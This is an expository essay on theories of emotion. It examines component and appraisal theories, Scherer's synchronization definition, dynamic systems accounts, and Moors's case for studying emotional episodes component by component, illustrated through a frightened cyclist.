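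Even if the proposal is right, it explains only why fear seems to be one thing, whereas an encompassing theorist needs to explain why it is one thing. Someone who has drunk too much coffee and skipped lunch may feel annoyed with a colleague and experience the discomfort as the colleague's doing. Goffin and Viera use cases like this to support their view, because people in them unite their experiences around something that isn't the real cause. But an encompassing theory says that fear contains the racing heart itself, not just the sensation of it, and a racing heart doesn't become part of fear just because it seems to be part of it.

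### Can part of the fear cause the fear?

Most appraisal theorists want to say that the cyclist is afraid because she judged that the car would hit her. An encompassing theory seems to rule this out, because a judgment that is part of the fear can't cause the whole of it.

Ellsworth (2013), in *Appraisal Theory*, replies that a component can also be a cause. Water causes a seed to become a plant and is also an essential component of the plant. The example works because plants take time to grow. The water that soaked into the seed on Monday helped to produce the plant that existed on Friday, but it didn't cause itself to be there on Monday. In the same way, a judgment in the first half second of an episode may cause the urge, the racing heart, the feeling and even a later, more alarmed judgment, but it doesn't cause that first half second.

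*Journeys to the Center of Emotion*, by Parkinson, quotes a more exact answer from Moors, who distinguishes the process of appraising from its output. The process takes the car as input and produces a representation of danger. This representation is the first component of the emotion and causes the others. The process comes before the emotion, so it can cause the fear the way a match causes a fire, by lighting the first bit of it. If this distinction holds, the objection applies only to the output.

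The distinction is probably not so neat in practice. Ellsworth thinks that any change in appraisal already involves changes in the brain and body, and is therefore an emotional change. She doubts that it makes sense to ask about causes in a process where every component keeps influencing the others. Another way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the claim that appraisals cause emotions. Brosch, in *Comment*, describes models of this kind, including that of Ortony, Clore and Collins, which treat appraisals as useful descriptions of the situations that distinguish one emotion from another. But dropping the claim also removes the explanation of how the car came to frighten the cyclist.

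Parkinson, a psychologist at Oxford, has several doubts about the empirical claim that the output of appraisal causes all the other components. Experiments show that changing how people appraise things can affect their bodies, faces and reported feelings, but other things affect them too. A sudden noise can make the heart jump by reflex, and people mimic each other's facial expressions. The screech of tyres might set the cyclist's heart racing before she had judged anything, in which case her judgment would have caused her urge but not her racing heart.

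The order of the components may also vary. A person may judge that something is a threat and then become afraid, or the judgement and the fear may develop together. Sometimes tiredness and other people's behaviour agitate a person before he looks for something to be angry about. Parkinson even allows that some people may become recognisably emotional without ever grasping what the situation means for them.

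Parkinson's studies of anger give this some support. When he asked people to recall occasions on which their anger or guilt had been unreasonable, they reported less of the appraisal that theorists expect. In a later study, he and his colleagues had people report new cases of anger as they came up, and the less reasonable the anger was, the less people held someone else accountable. An appraisal theorist could answer that these people blamed someone without noticing it, or that they were frustrated and not angry. Parkinson mentions both replies, and choosing between them would take a measure of unconscious blame that both sides accept.

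These findings are the biggest problem for the strict rule. If someone seems angry but doesn't blame anybody, the rule implies that either blame isn't part of anger or that person isn't angry. The findings are a smaller problem for appraisal theories that give blame a leading role in anger, since blame can still cause most of the other components most of the time.

### When does the fear start and stop?

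Shortly before the car appeared, the cyclist was judging the gap between two parked vans. She wanted to get through it, her heart was beating fast from the climb, she was squinting into the sun, and she felt warm. All five components were active, but she was not having an emotion, or at least not one anybody would remark on. These components are active all day, mostly for reasons unrelated to emotion. This makes it difficult to tell an emotional episode apart from the background activity, a difficulty the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti calls the boundary problem.

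An encompassing theorist will say that an emotion consists of *changes* in the components, but those happen constantly too. Ellsworth thinks that emotional experience usually starts when a person notices something new. The heart slows for a moment, the eyes widen, the head turns, the person stops what they were doing, and their experience changes. Even a pigeon can cause all this, and if it doesn't matter to the person, the emotion develops no further. Ellsworth would call even this first moment emotional, something like interest, while others would say that it only prepares the person for emotion. She considers the choice between these descriptions an arbitrary preference about words that no experiment could settle.

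Parkinson questions whether an emotion has a first moment. Looking for one assumes that people have no emotion until some special ingredient is added. The cyclist may have been uneasy on that road for ten minutes before the car moved. If so, parts of her fear were already in place, and it would be hard to say which of them belonged to the new episode.

The end of the episode is no clearer, because the components don't stop together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the changes in the cyclist ran like this:

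| Component | Seconds after the car appears |
|---|---|
| Judgment of danger | 0.2 to 3 |
| Urge to brake | 0.3 to 2 |
| Changed face | 0.5 to 4 |
| Feeling afraid | 0.5 to 90 |
| Racing heart | 1 to 240 |

The fear lasted one second if fear requires all five components at once, and a second and a half if it requires an urge and a feeling. It lasted about a minute and a half by Clore and Ortony's rule, and four minutes if fear continues until the last change has died away.

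A defender of the strict rule could say that the components needn't overlap, so long as all five occur at some point in the episode. Checking that requires first knowing where the episode begins and ends.

### Emotions that unfold over time

Some philosophers think an emotion is unified over time, not at any single moment. Peter Goldie argued in 2000 that an emotion's thoughts, feelings and bodily changes belong together because they are part of a narrative of someone's life. This account suits grief better than the fright of a near miss on a bicycle. In the year after her husband's death, a widow sleeps, fills in forms, laughs at lunch with a friend and cries over a glove. She may have none of the components of grief while she is laughing, yet it is natural to say that she has been grieving all year, which a rule that counts components at a moment can't explain.

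Jenefer Robinson and other later writers also stress how emotions develop. According to Goffin and Viera, the strongest version of this view is that no snapshot of a person's experience could show what makes it emotional. Goffin and Viera don't take sides on whether unity at a moment or unity over time comes first, but they insist that unity at a moment exists, because Nick seems to feel his bodily changes, his urge and his sense of danger all at once. They think their theory also covers longer stretches, since people usually perceive events as lasting for a while. Nick could then experience a whole minute of changes as one effect of the spider.

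The appeal to narrative leaves it unclear what unites the parts of an emotion. If the story the widow tells about herself unites them, then babies and mice have no unified emotions, because they tell no stories. If they are united by real connections between the events, such as the death causing both the tears and the sleeplessness, then the story only describes a unity that was already there. A shared cause also isn't enough to make events part of her grief, since the death also caused the forms she had to fill in, which hardly belong to it.

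Narratives can also continue after the emotions they are supposed to unite have ended. The cyclist may tell her friends about one episode that began when the car swung out and ended with her shouting at the driver at the red light. She was frightened at the start and angry at the end, so the fear can't be the whole episode. A theorist who wants to equate the two still has to say where the fear stopped.

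## The view that an emotion is the synchronization of components

Scherer (1993), in *Neuroscience Projections to Current Debates in Emotion Psychology*, holds that an emotion begins when the organism's subsystems start to work in unison and ends when they go back to working independently. On this view, it would be easier to say when the cyclist's fear stopped, because the fear would last only as long as its components worked together.

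Scherer's reason for this view is that emotions prepare people for emergencies. In an interview with Scarantino (2015), *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*, he argues that animals in complex surroundings couldn't get by on reflexes, which attach one fixed response to one kind of trigger. An emotion also prepares a response very quickly, but lets the animal change it as events unfold. Preparing for something important can take all of an animal's resources, and they have to work together. A cyclist would be badly prepared for a car if her heart sped up but her hands stayed slack and her eyes wandered to a shop window.

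This view also offers an answer to Prinz's Problem of Plenty, the question of what makes many components one emotion. The cyclist's racing heart is part of her fear, and the smell of rain isn't, because only her heart changes in step with her judgment, urge and facial expression.

### Scherer's definition, clause by clause

In 2005 Scherer defined an emotion as an episode of "interrelated, synchronized changes" in "all or most" of the organism's five subsystems, in response to an event that the organism evaluates as relevant to its major concerns.

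Scherer holds that an emotion is an episode with a beginning and an end, and he expects it to be short because synchronizing the components taxes the organism. He therefore classes love as a lasting attitude, not an emotion, though he admits that this may seem prosaic. Love, in his view, makes strong emotions more likely when the loved person is around.

The changes must be interrelated as well as synchronized. When it starts to rain, people across a square put up their umbrellas at about the same moment, but none of them does it because of the others. The cyclist's heartbeat, expression and urge would change in the same way if the car set off each one separately. Scherer thinks that these changes also affect one another, as people in an audience do when they clap in time.

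Synchronized components can change at different times. A face can change in half a second, whereas a heart takes longer to speed up and much longer to slow down. Researchers have to allow for these lags, which makes synchronization hard to detect. This is partly why Scherer and his colleagues, in a large study of stress, had trouble establishing how the changes in different subsystems were related.

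"All or most" is looser than the 1993 definition, which required all the major subsystems. So Nick, whose drug keeps his heart steady, can be afraid of the spider if his other components are synchronized. Scherer doesn't specify how many subsystems make "most".

The event in the last clause can be internal, such as a memory or a sudden hormonal change. But it has to matter to the person, so the slipping bar of soap usually doesn't qualify.

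Scherer uses features like these to distinguish emotions from other states that people often call emotions. He rates each kind of state on eight features, and the table shows three of them. "Utilitarian" emotions are the ordinary ones, which help people adapt to events that affect their wellbeing.

| Kind of state | Example | Synchronization | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Liking sweet things | Very low | Low | Medium |
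| Attitudes | Loving someone | Very low | Medium | High |
| Moods | Being gloomy | Low | Medium | High |
| Affect dispositions | Being an irritable person | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Interpersonal stances | Being cold towards a guest | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Aesthetic emotions | Awe at a piece of music | Medium to high | Low to medium | Low |
| Utilitarian emotions | Fear, anger | Very high | High | Low |

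Synchronization and duration are the only two of the eight features that separate both kinds of emotion from everything else. Intensity does not separate them, since a gloomy mood can be as intense as awe. Scherer assumed these ratings rather than measuring them, so they are more useful for explaining his view than for supporting it.

### How the components come to move together

The Component Process Model is Scherer's theory of how appraisal produces synchronization. Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008), in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization*, describe four groups of appraisal checks. In the cyclist they might go like this:

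1. Relevance: something has moved suddenly, and it is coming towards her.
2. Implications: it will probably hit her.
3. Coping potential: she may be able to stop in time.
4. Normative significance: the driver should have looked.

Each result changes the cyclist's attention, memory and motivation, which then influence further checks, and sends signals to her muscles, glands and heart. By the time she appraises whether she can stop, her eyes are on the car and her arms are tense, so the result acts on a body that earlier results have already changed. A change in one subsystem also leads to changes in the others. The checks keep repeating because the car is closer now, or she has braked. Her fear may turn into relief, or into anger if the driver's carelessness comes to matter most.

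Grandjean and colleagues think the checks reach their results in a fixed order, mainly because the later ones depend on the results of the earlier ones. The cyclist can't work out how to cope with something she hasn't registered. But the checks themselves run in parallel, and at several levels, from inborn pattern matching through learned habits to conscious thought. The simpler levels are faster, and if they produce a clear enough result, the slower ones may contribute nothing.

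Grandjean and Scherer tested this order in two experiments by recording electrical activity from the scalps of people looking at pictures. A pattern specific to novelty appeared about 90 milliseconds after the picture, and a pattern specific to relevance for the task followed about 50 milliseconds later. In the second experiment, the brain responded to a picture's pleasantness before it responded to whether the picture helped the participant's goal, and one effect of the goal appeared only after about 600 milliseconds. These results are good reasons to think that people appraise events in roughly the predicted order, but they are not evidence that appraisal then synchronizes the heart, the face and the urge to act.

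In the model, feeling monitors the other components, bringing together information about what they are doing and how well coordinated they are. Much of this monitoring stays unconscious, and people can put only part of the rest into words. Grandjean and colleagues suggest that the monitoring becomes conscious when synchronization is strong enough and lasts long enough. They argue that strong synchronization uses a lot of resources and that automatic processes probably can't bring it under control. The person has to respond more deliberately, for example by reconsidering how dangerous the car is, and this usually requires consciousness.

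This gives feeling two roles that are hard to combine: it is both one of the five components that synchronize and a result of their synchronization. The phrase "all or most" makes the roles easier to combine, because the other four components could synchronize first and the feeling could join them a moment later. The cyclist who brakes in alarm but feels nothing until she gets home could then have been afraid on the road, but only if the synchronization was weak or brief. Strong and lasting fear should always be felt. Researchers could test this unusually definite claim about unfelt emotions if they had a good measure of synchronization.

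### Working apart, then together

Scherer's view depends on the claim that when a person is not having an emotion, their subsystems work fairly independently. On a quiet street, the cyclist's heart supplies her legs with blood while she wonders what to have for dinner and squints at the sun. When the car appears, all her subsystems start working on the same task. On his view, an emotion requires this change from relative independence to coordination, so a person whose components were always equally coordinated would not always be having an emotion.

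Without this condition, any coordination would count as emotion, and people would be emotional from birth to death, because the parts of a living body always affect one another to some extent. Scherer can also use the condition to answer Colombetti's boundary problem. Before the car appeared, the cyclist's components were active but not yet working together.

Grandjean and colleagues call the subsystems "highly interdependent". This can be consistent with the claim that they are independent, because the subsystems may be permanently connected but affect one another strongly only when something important happens. In 1993 Scherer described them as highly interrelated "during the emotion episode", which fits this interpretation.

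A more serious difficulty is that ordinary activities also require coordination. The cyclist has to look, steer, breathe and pedal at the right moments to ride between the two parked vans. Scherer says only that the subsystems are "relatively" independent in such cases. Riding through the gap then differs from being afraid of the car in degree, and he told Scarantino that researchers still lack the statistical tools to set a threshold.

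The view predicts that the brain doesn't need special low-level structures that deal only with emotion, because emotions consist of ordinary subsystems working together. It also predicts that no injury will damage emotion but leave perception, memory, reasoning and motivation untouched. Jaak Panksepp argued that the brain does have primitive circuits for particular emotions, but Scherer found the evidence unconvincing. If Panksepp were right, the prediction would be wrong, though Scherer could still say that such a circuit only starts the synchronization.

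### An episode or a relation?

Scherer's definition can be read in two ways. On one reading, the cyclist's fear is an episode that contains her judgment, urge, racing heart, changed facial expression and feeling, and it counts as an emotion because these components are synchronized. On the other, her fear is the synchronization itself, which is a relation among the components, as being in step is a relation among marching soldiers.

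Scherer's wording supports both readings. In 2005 he defined an emotion as an episode and called synchronization a "necessary criterion" and one of the most important features of emotion. This suggests the first reading, since a thing is not identical to one of its features. But two pages after the definition he wrote that the special nature of emotion "consists of the coordination and synchronization of all of these systems", which suggests the second.

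His other publications don't settle the matter. The title of his chapter *Emotions as Episodes of Subsystem Synchronization Driven by Nonlinear Appraisal Processes* (2000) fits either reading. *The evolutionary origin of multimodal synchronization in emotional expression* (2013) defines emotions as episodes "characterized by a high degree of coordination", which is the first reading. In 2022 he described emotion as a process of synchronization among components that keep affecting one another. That is closer to the second reading, although the same article summarizes what happens in an emotional episode.

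The working definition he published with the philosopher Kevin Mulligan in 2012 doesn't even mention synchronization. It requires an emotion to be about something, to contain bodily changes that the person feels, and to be triggered by an appraisal and guided by the same appraisal or another. The omission doesn't show that he had changed his mind, because the definition lists only some necessary conditions and was meant to help researchers from different disciplines understand one another. He probably never needed to choose between the two readings, because a researcher would measure the same things under either.

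The choice does affect what could have caused the fear. On the first reading, a judgment can't cause the whole fear because the fear includes that judgment, which is also a problem for the encompassing theorist. The second reading avoids this problem. An early judgment could bring the other components and later judgments into line, just as a drummer can get a company to march in step even if he is marching too.

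The second reading explains the properties of fear less well. Fear is unpleasant, it is about the car, and it makes the cyclist want to brake. An episode can have these properties because it contains a feeling, a judgment and an urge. Synchronization isn't unpleasant in itself, and it isn't about anything.

Synchronization alone also cannot distinguish fear from anger, since both involve it. Scherer thinks there are as many emotions as there are distinguishable patterns of appraisal and response, so a definition of fear has to mention the judgment of danger and perhaps the urge to escape. A defender of the second reading could use Reisenzein's sunburn analogy here, but then, as with the feeling theory, much of what people say about fear would really be about something else.

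Intensity is also a problem for this view. If fear is synchronization, stronger fear should be more synchronized, and Scherer told Scarantino that a measure of synchrony would help to determine an emotion's intensity. This may be true in general, but a slight worry could be well coordinated and a panic poorly coordinated, with the person freezing, shouting and running in the wrong direction. Scherer's table rates intensity and synchronization separately, which makes more sense if one can be high while the other is low.

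So the first reading is closer to what people mean by "fear", but the second better identifies what is new when the car appears, because all the components were already there.

### Emotions without a leader

Scherer has long borrowed ideas from dynamic systems theory, the study of how systems with interacting parts change over time. In a 2000 chapter, he emphasizes two, coupled oscillators and hysteresis. Two pendulum clocks on the same beam are coupled oscillators because each affects the other by moving the beam slightly, and they may end up swinging in time. Hysteresis means that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. For example, an apology that would have stopped the cyclist from getting angry may not be enough to calm her down once she is angry. These ideas would help explain how components could synchronize rather suddenly and then stay synchronized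 for a while.

Scherer (2009), in *Emotions are emergent processes*, also calls emotions "emergent", meaning that they arise from the interaction of their parts. But in his model, one component, appraisal, usually starts the synchronization and determines its course, although the other components affect appraisal in return.

The Toronto psychologist Marc Lewis puts more emphasis on the loop. In his account, as *Emotional metacontrol of attention* summarizes it, internal states are attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into. Feedback between appraisal and emotion moves a person from one state to another. The cyclist's tension makes her look out for danger, so the next van seems threatening too and makes her tenser. Other feedback dampens the changes. Lewis treats appraisals, like emotions, as wholes that emerge from simpler interactions, so the process does not begin with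 a finished judgment that controls the rest.

Colombetti extends the system beyond the brain. *The Future of Musical Emotions* describes the three levels at which she studies emotional episodes: the coordination of muscles in expression, the self-organizing activity of the brain, and the person's interaction with the environment. On this account, the pattern of the cyclist's fear may depend on the narrow road and her bicycle as well as on her appraisals.

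These accounts fit Parkinson's cases better than Scherer's does. Someone who is tired and agitated first, and only later finds something to be angry about, is a slightly awkward case for a theory in which appraisal comes first, but not for one in which the process can start anywhere. However, sleep and steady walking are plausibly attractors too, so a dynamic systems theorist needs a further criterion to say which attractors are emotions. Scherer can use the appraisal of something important as his criterion.

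*Emotions as emergent properties* (2023) uses the same approach to explain what an emotion does once it exists. It describes emotions as products of their parts that constrain those parts over time through feedback. While the cyclist is afraid, for instance, she can't easily relax her grip or think about dinner. The pattern at one moment limits what the parts can do at the next, which avoids the puzzle of how a whole could act on the parts that make it up at that same instant. Fear would then be more than a name for several changes that happen together. A sceptic could reply that her judgment keeps her grip tight and her tense body keeps her mind on the road, so the parts constrain one another and the whole has no effect of its own.

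The psychologist Jens Lange and his colleagues avoid that problem in a statistical model from 2020. The usual models treat an emotion as something unobserved that either causes the components or results from them. In their network model, an emotion is the system of components that affect one another. This is close to the first reading of Scherer, since the components belong to the emotion. But the connections in a network can exist while the components are mostly inactive, just as the cyclist may still be disposed to tense up at danger while she is asleep. A network theorist therefore needs something like Scherer's change into coordination to say when she is actually afraid.

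### Hard exercise and other synchronized states

On another day, the cyclist trains on a steep hill with no traffic. Her heart and breathing speed up with her legs, her face contorts, she judges the distance to the top, she wants to keep going, and she feels the effort. All five components change together, and they return to normal after she stops. If synchronization were enough for an emotion, the climb would be an emotion, and few people would accept that.

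Scherer can use the appraisal clause to give a good reply. Nothing important has happened to the cyclist, who simply decided to train, and in 2005 Scherer explicitly excluded states that result from an intentional decision. Her heart also keeps pace with her legs because her muscles need oxygen, whatever she thinks of the hill. The clause excludes sneezes too, since they coordinate the chest, throat and face without any appraisal. But because the appraisal clause is needed to exclude both cases, an emotion can't be synchronization alone and is at most synchronization that involves appraisal.

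The clause is less helpful when the exercise matters to the person. In an Olympic final, the starting gun matters greatly to a sprinter, and his whole body responds to it at once. He may well be excited, but his excitement isn't the same as his running, and the definition doesn't clearly separate the two. Scherer could say that the emotion includes only the changes driven by appraisal, not those driven by the muscles' need for oxygen. That distinction is sensible but hard to apply when both affect the same heartbeat.

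Another example is an experienced lifeguard who sees a child go under and dives in. She appraises the event as important, and her attention, muscles, heart and intentions work together, but she might say afterwards that she felt quite calm. By Scherer's definition, she probably had an emotion. He might accept this, since he thinks there are many more emotions than words for them, but the lifeguard wouldn't describe it that way.

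Scherer himself also weakens the appraisal clause. In 1993 he called appraisal the "privileged entry point" to emotion but allowed that other subsystems could start the synchronization. He had in mind experiments by Paul Ekman, Robert Levenson and their colleagues, who told people which facial muscles to move, one after another, without naming an emotion. When these movements produced an emotional expression, the participants showed some of the matching bodily changes and tended to report the matching feeling. Not everyone accepts that they did this without imagining anything emotional. But if an emotion can start with facial movements, it needn't be a response to an appraisal, so we can't exclude the climb just because it starts with leg movements.

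A better version of the clause would require appraisal to be among the synchronized components without requiring it to come first. The training climb would still not be an emotion, however hard it was, as long as the cyclist didn't think anything important was at stake. Suppose halfway up she notices a pain in her chest and takes it for a heart attack. Her racing heart would then become part of her fear, even though the climb caused it. This revision doesn't help with the sprinter, who has a great deal at stake from the start.

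The definition works better for some patients whose brain damage makes them burst into tears or laughter for no reason. Their faces, voices and autonomic nervous systems act together, but the patients neither appraise anything as sad or funny nor feel sadness or amusement. Scherer concludes that they are not having an emotion, except perhaps anger, shame or fear at losing control, and some of the patients agree. Only two of the five subsystems act together, while the definition requires most of them, and the tears are not a response to any appraisal. The tears would be an emotion under Clore and Ortony's two-component rule.

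## Moors's analysis and her case for giving up the question

A patient who bursts into tears for no reason is having an emotion under Clore and Ortony's rule but not under Scherer's definition, and each side can defend its answer. In 2017 Moors argued that researchers should stop asking which part of an episode is the emotion. She based this argument on an account of how scientists turn an everyday word into a scientific term.

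### From everyday word to scientific definition

Moors, in *Demystifying Emotions* (2022), divides this work into four stages and illustrates them with her example of water:

1. Researchers start with a working definition, a list of surface features that people use to recognise the thing. Water is the clear, odourless fluid in rivers and rain.
2. They look for an explanation, which may be causal or constitutive. Chemists propose that water consists of H2O.
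3. They test the explanation. Chemists collect samples of what people call water and check whether they are H2O.
4. If the explanation holds up, it replaces the surface features and becomes the scientific definition. "Water" now means H2O, and chemists can go on to ask why sugar dissolves in it and oil doesn't.

The working definition of emotion is longer. Emotions typically follow events that matter to a person. They are short, intense, and pleasant or unpleasant. They are about something, start automatically, are hard to stop, and often look irrational. This definition is provisional, so a theorist may conclude that emotions are perfectly rational, but then has to explain why they seem irrational.

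At the second stage, a theorist decides which ingredients in the working definition are parts of the emotion and which are its causes or consequences. At the fourth stage, this decision becomes the definition, often before anyone has finished testing it.

Testing does little to correct the decision anyway. Moors notes that researchers have tested the older theories' causal explanations, such as whether certain appraisals lead to fear or whether fear has its own brain circuit, but not their constitutive ones. This is probably because nobody knows what a constitutive test would look like. A chemist can analyse a glass of water because everyone agrees that the water is what's in the glass. But a sample of fear is a whole episode, and we couldn't tell which part is the fear from even a perfect record of it, like that of the cyclist's two seconds.

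Some definitions are still better than others. Moors judges them by two main standards, which she takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A definition has similarity if it covers roughly the things people already call by that name. It has fruitfulness if what researchers learn about one thing it covers also holds for the rest. This requires those things to have something deep in common, such as their constitution, causal mechanism or function.

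Diamond does well on both because all diamonds consist of one mineral, whereas jade does not, because the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Keeping both minerals under the name preserves its everyday meaning, but a discovery about jadeite may not hold for nephrite. Dropping one solves that problem, but then much of what people call jade would no longer count as jade.

Scientists have made such trades in different ways. Biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. For lemons, people use a cluster definition, a list of typical features (oval, yellow, sour), some of which a particular lemon may lack. No rule determines how much similarity to give up for how much fruitfulness. According to *Re-Assessing James* (2026), Moors objects that James wrongly insists that all emotions are embodied and ignores emotions such as hope. Her objection concerns similarity, and James, who limited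 his claim to the "standard" emotions, could answer that he was only narrowing the category, as biologists did when they excluded whales from the fish.

Moors calls researchers "vindicators" if they expect science to confirm that emotions, or most of them, belong together. Sceptics, who don't expect this, date back at least to the psychologist Elizabeth Duffy in the 1930s, but most theorists are vindicators.

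### From one component to all five

Moors orders theories from narrow to broad by how much they include in the emotion. The table gives some of her examples.

| What the emotion includes | Theorists |
|---|---|
| Only an evaluation | Robert Solomon, Martha Nussbaum, Christine Tappolet |
| Only a motivation | Gilbert Ryle, Ira Roseman |
| Only a brain mechanism | Silvan Tomkins, Paul Ekman |
| Only a bodily response | John Watson |
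| Only a feeling | David Hume, Joseph LeDoux, Rainer Reisenzein |
| Two or three components | William McDougall, Richard Lazarus |
| All five components | John Dewey, Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, Klaus Scherer |

Some theorists are hard to place in a single row. Moors lists Frijda with two or three components for a 2009 work and with all five for a 2011 work he wrote with Gerrod Parrott. She counts Lazarus among those who include appraisal in the emotion, whereas Prinz reads him as leaving it out. Most theorists in the bottom row don't require all five components in every case. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, for example, require only the cognitive and motivational ones, and Antonio Damasio requires a special kind of brain activity.

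Where a theorist falls in the table depends partly on what they want from a definition. According to Moors, philosophers try to include in the emotion as many features of the working definition as possible, and many also want the emotion to have few parts. Psychologists care more about mechanisms, seldom worry about the number of parts, and rarely defend their choice of components at length.

### Four ways to answer an objection

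A critic might object that a judgment theory of emotion leaves out feeling, since a road engineer can judge a junction dangerous without being afraid of it. Moors describes four strategies for dealing with such objections, three of which come from Scarantino and de Sousa.

The theorist can stretch the favoured component (the "elastic" strategy). For example, the theorist might say that fear is a judgment in a wider sense, one that covers noticing, imagining and being gripped by a thought. Defenders of judgment theories did something like this when they widened "cognition" from beliefs to information processing in general. This risks making the theory trivial, because the engineer processes information too, so the wider definition includes him again.

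Adding a component handles the engineer more cleanly. If fear is a judgment of danger plus a feeling, he isn't afraid, because he has only the judgment. But the theorist then has to say what unites the two parts. Critics also complain that this "add-on" strategy is too easy, since anyone can meet any objection by adding another component. The philosopher Peter Goldie was less troubled by this. He suggested that a theory could just as well exclude no more than necessary as include no more than necessary. Moors partly defends psychologists who add every component, because they explain how the components affect one another.

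The theorist can also replace the component with a different one. Many philosophers have replaced judgment with perception, so that the frightened cyclist perceives the danger while the engineer only works it out. Philosophers tend to find this strategy more promising because the emotion still has a single part. But it usually amounts to replacing the old theory with a new one, which has its own problems. For example, people can ask someone for reasons for being afraid, but not for seeing red.

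Finally, the theorist can treat the missing item as a cause or consequence of the emotion. A judgment theorist might say that an unpleasant feeling usually results from fear without being part of it. This explains why fear is usually unpleasant, but it doesn't solve the problem of the engineer, who has made the judgment and would therefore have to be afraid. The strategy suits Reisenzein's theory better, because he can say that a belief about the car causes the fear, though the fear itself isn't about the car.

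Theorists can answer a counterexample in four ways, so they hardly ever have to give up a constitutive theory because of one. Each answer has a drawback, but theorists also disagree about how serious the drawbacks are. For example, a theorist who doesn't mind extra components will see almost no drawback in adding a feeling.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

Moors is among the sceptical theorists who think it arbitrary whether one identifies an emotion with one component, another, or all of them. She suggests that this probably explains why theorists still disagree. She also objects to theories that make appraisal both a part of the emotion and its cause. She proposes that researchers stop trying to explain emotions and instead start from emotional episodes, whose contents they largely agree on, and explain each component.

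Lasting disagreement is weak evidence that a choice is arbitrary. Geologists and physicists argued for decades about the age of the earth, even though it had a definite age. Disagreement can also last because people want different things, and Moors's own comparison of philosophers and psychologists suggests that this is partly why the disagreement about emotion has lasted.

"Arbitrary" is also too strong if it means that theorists have no reasons for their definitions. Reisenzein argues from timing, intensity, and what sadness is about. Some definitions are also plainly bad, because if fear were just a racing heart, everyone who ran upstairs would be afraid.

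It is easier to defend the more modest claim that several definitions are about equally good and nothing determines which is best. The four strategies and the lack of a constitutive test support this claim better than the number of rival theories does. Moors needs no stronger claim, because if researchers can study the cyclist's urge, heart and feeling without deciding which of them is the fear, they can postpone that decision whether or not it is arbitrary.

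### Explaining the components one at a time

Moors tries this out on behaviour and experience. For behaviour, she distinguishes two mechanisms. In a stimulus-driven mechanism, an inborn or learned association links the sight of a car to an urge to brake. A goal-directed mechanism compares a cyclist's options (braking, swerving, shouting) by how much the cyclist values the outcomes and how likely each action is to produce them. It then produces an urge to take the action with the highest expected value.

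Many theorists in effect assign emotional behaviour to the first mechanism, because it is fast and often seems foolish, and have the second plan or correct it afterwards. Moors thinks the goal-directed mechanism is mainly responsible for the behaviour from the start. Someone who wrecks a relationship by fighting may care more about status than about the relationship, without wanting to admit it, or may not see what else to do. The behaviour is fast and hard to stop because the goal matters so much.

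Moors proposes a way to test her account against the appraisal theories she discusses. Two people face each other in a street fight. One thinks he is stronger, and the other notices an escape route. Both can control the situation, so the appraisal theories predict that both will at first have an urge to fight. Moors predicts that the second will have an urge to flee. Researchers could look for these early urges in people's reaction times or in how their muscles respond when a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain. When she wrote this, few studies had compared the two accounts directly. In her book, Moors adds that her laboratory had repeatedly failed to confirm appraisal theories' predictions about action tendencies, which was one reason she moved away from those theories.

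Her account of experience is simpler. A judgment or an urge already represents something, so it only has to become strong and stable enough to be conscious. A racing heart doesn't represent anything, so the cyclist first has to perceive it, and that perception can then become conscious.

Both accounts have the advantage of not requiring a decision about which part is the fear. But a list of components isn't neutral. Partly because the usual five overlap, Moors proposes a different list: the raw stimulus, representations of how things are, representations of goals, bodily responses, and overt behaviour. Feeling is no longer a separate item, because representations of either kind can be conscious or unconscious. Reisenzein's signal, which feels good or bad without representing anything, has no obvious place on this list, so starting from these components already decides part of the argument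 with him.

### Russell's looser episodes

James Russell proposed replacing "emotion" with "emotional episode" in 2003, well before Moors did, but they disagree about how strongly the components influence one another. On Russell's view, as Moors describes it, the influence is only weak, because the stimulus also acts on each component separately. The screech of tyres might speed up the cyclist's heart while the sight of the car makes her brake, and neither change would depend much on the other. Russell therefore suggests leaving behaviour to researchers who study behaviour in general, and experience to those who study consciousness.

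Appraisal theorists reply that a stimulus has almost all its effects through appraisal. Moors agrees, but first widens the cognitive component to include weighing possible actions. She argues that when people see danger but don't want to flee, other information is also affecting them, such as their other goals.

This shows that weak associations between components, which many experiments have found, needn't mean weak causal links. A car's accelerator strongly affects its speed, but in hilly country the two may be poorly correlated. But if other goals can always explain why danger didn't lead to flight, no result could count against the claim that the links are strong unless researchers measure those goals independently.

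Russell's theory gives a special role to categorization. He thinks people have a "core affect", a simple feeling that is more or less pleasant and more or less aroused, and that they sometimes categorize it as fear or anger. In one experiment that Moors cites, Lindquist, Barrett and colleagues had participants repeat an emotion word either three times or 30 times, enough to make the word seem to lose its meaning. Participants were worse at recognising the emotion in a face after 30 repetitions, so concepts seem to matter for how people see emotions in others. In another study, people who had attended to a fearful or an angry person in a picture later differed in how much risk they took, which is indirect evidence that they interpreted their own state differently.

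Moors argues that categorizing a feeling as fear does not distinguish emotional episodes from others, because people use the same mechanism to categorize states that have nothing to do with emotion.

### Water and air

Moors thinks emotion will turn out to be more like air than like water. Aristotle thought air was one of four basic materials, but chemists found that it is a mixture of nitrogen, oxygen and other gases, so they gave up air as a chemical category and studied the gases in it. Moors's view is a bigger claim than the one about arbitrariness, because it implies that even emotional episodes have too little in common to form a scientific category, and that only the components do.

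Moors considers three features that might distinguish emotional episodes from others: more important goals, more urgent action tendencies, and more synchronized components. She accepts that ranking episodes by these features matches ordinary people's rankings fairly well. But all three are matters of degree, so losing the soap in the shower is far less emotional than losing a friend, but not completely unemotional. More importantly, she sees no reason to think that the mind uses one mechanism for important goals and another for trivial ones. A definition based on these features therefore has similarity but not fruitfulness.

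Moors's argument depends heavily on the example of the bar of soap. If she is right that the components are strongly linked, an emotional episode is more like a machine whose parts drive one another than like a mixture of gases, and a vindicator could say that emotions have this causal organization in common. Moors answers that groping for the soap has the same organization. Russell doesn't need this answer because he thinks the components are only loosely connected, so the comparison with air fits his theory better than hers.

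According to Queen Mary University of London's *Thomas Dixon responds to psychologist Agnes Moors on emotions*, philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries debated a similar question, whether an emotion resembles a chemical compound or only a physical mixture. A compound has properties its elements lack, so a theorist who thinks emotions are compounds should be able to name something the components do only in combination.

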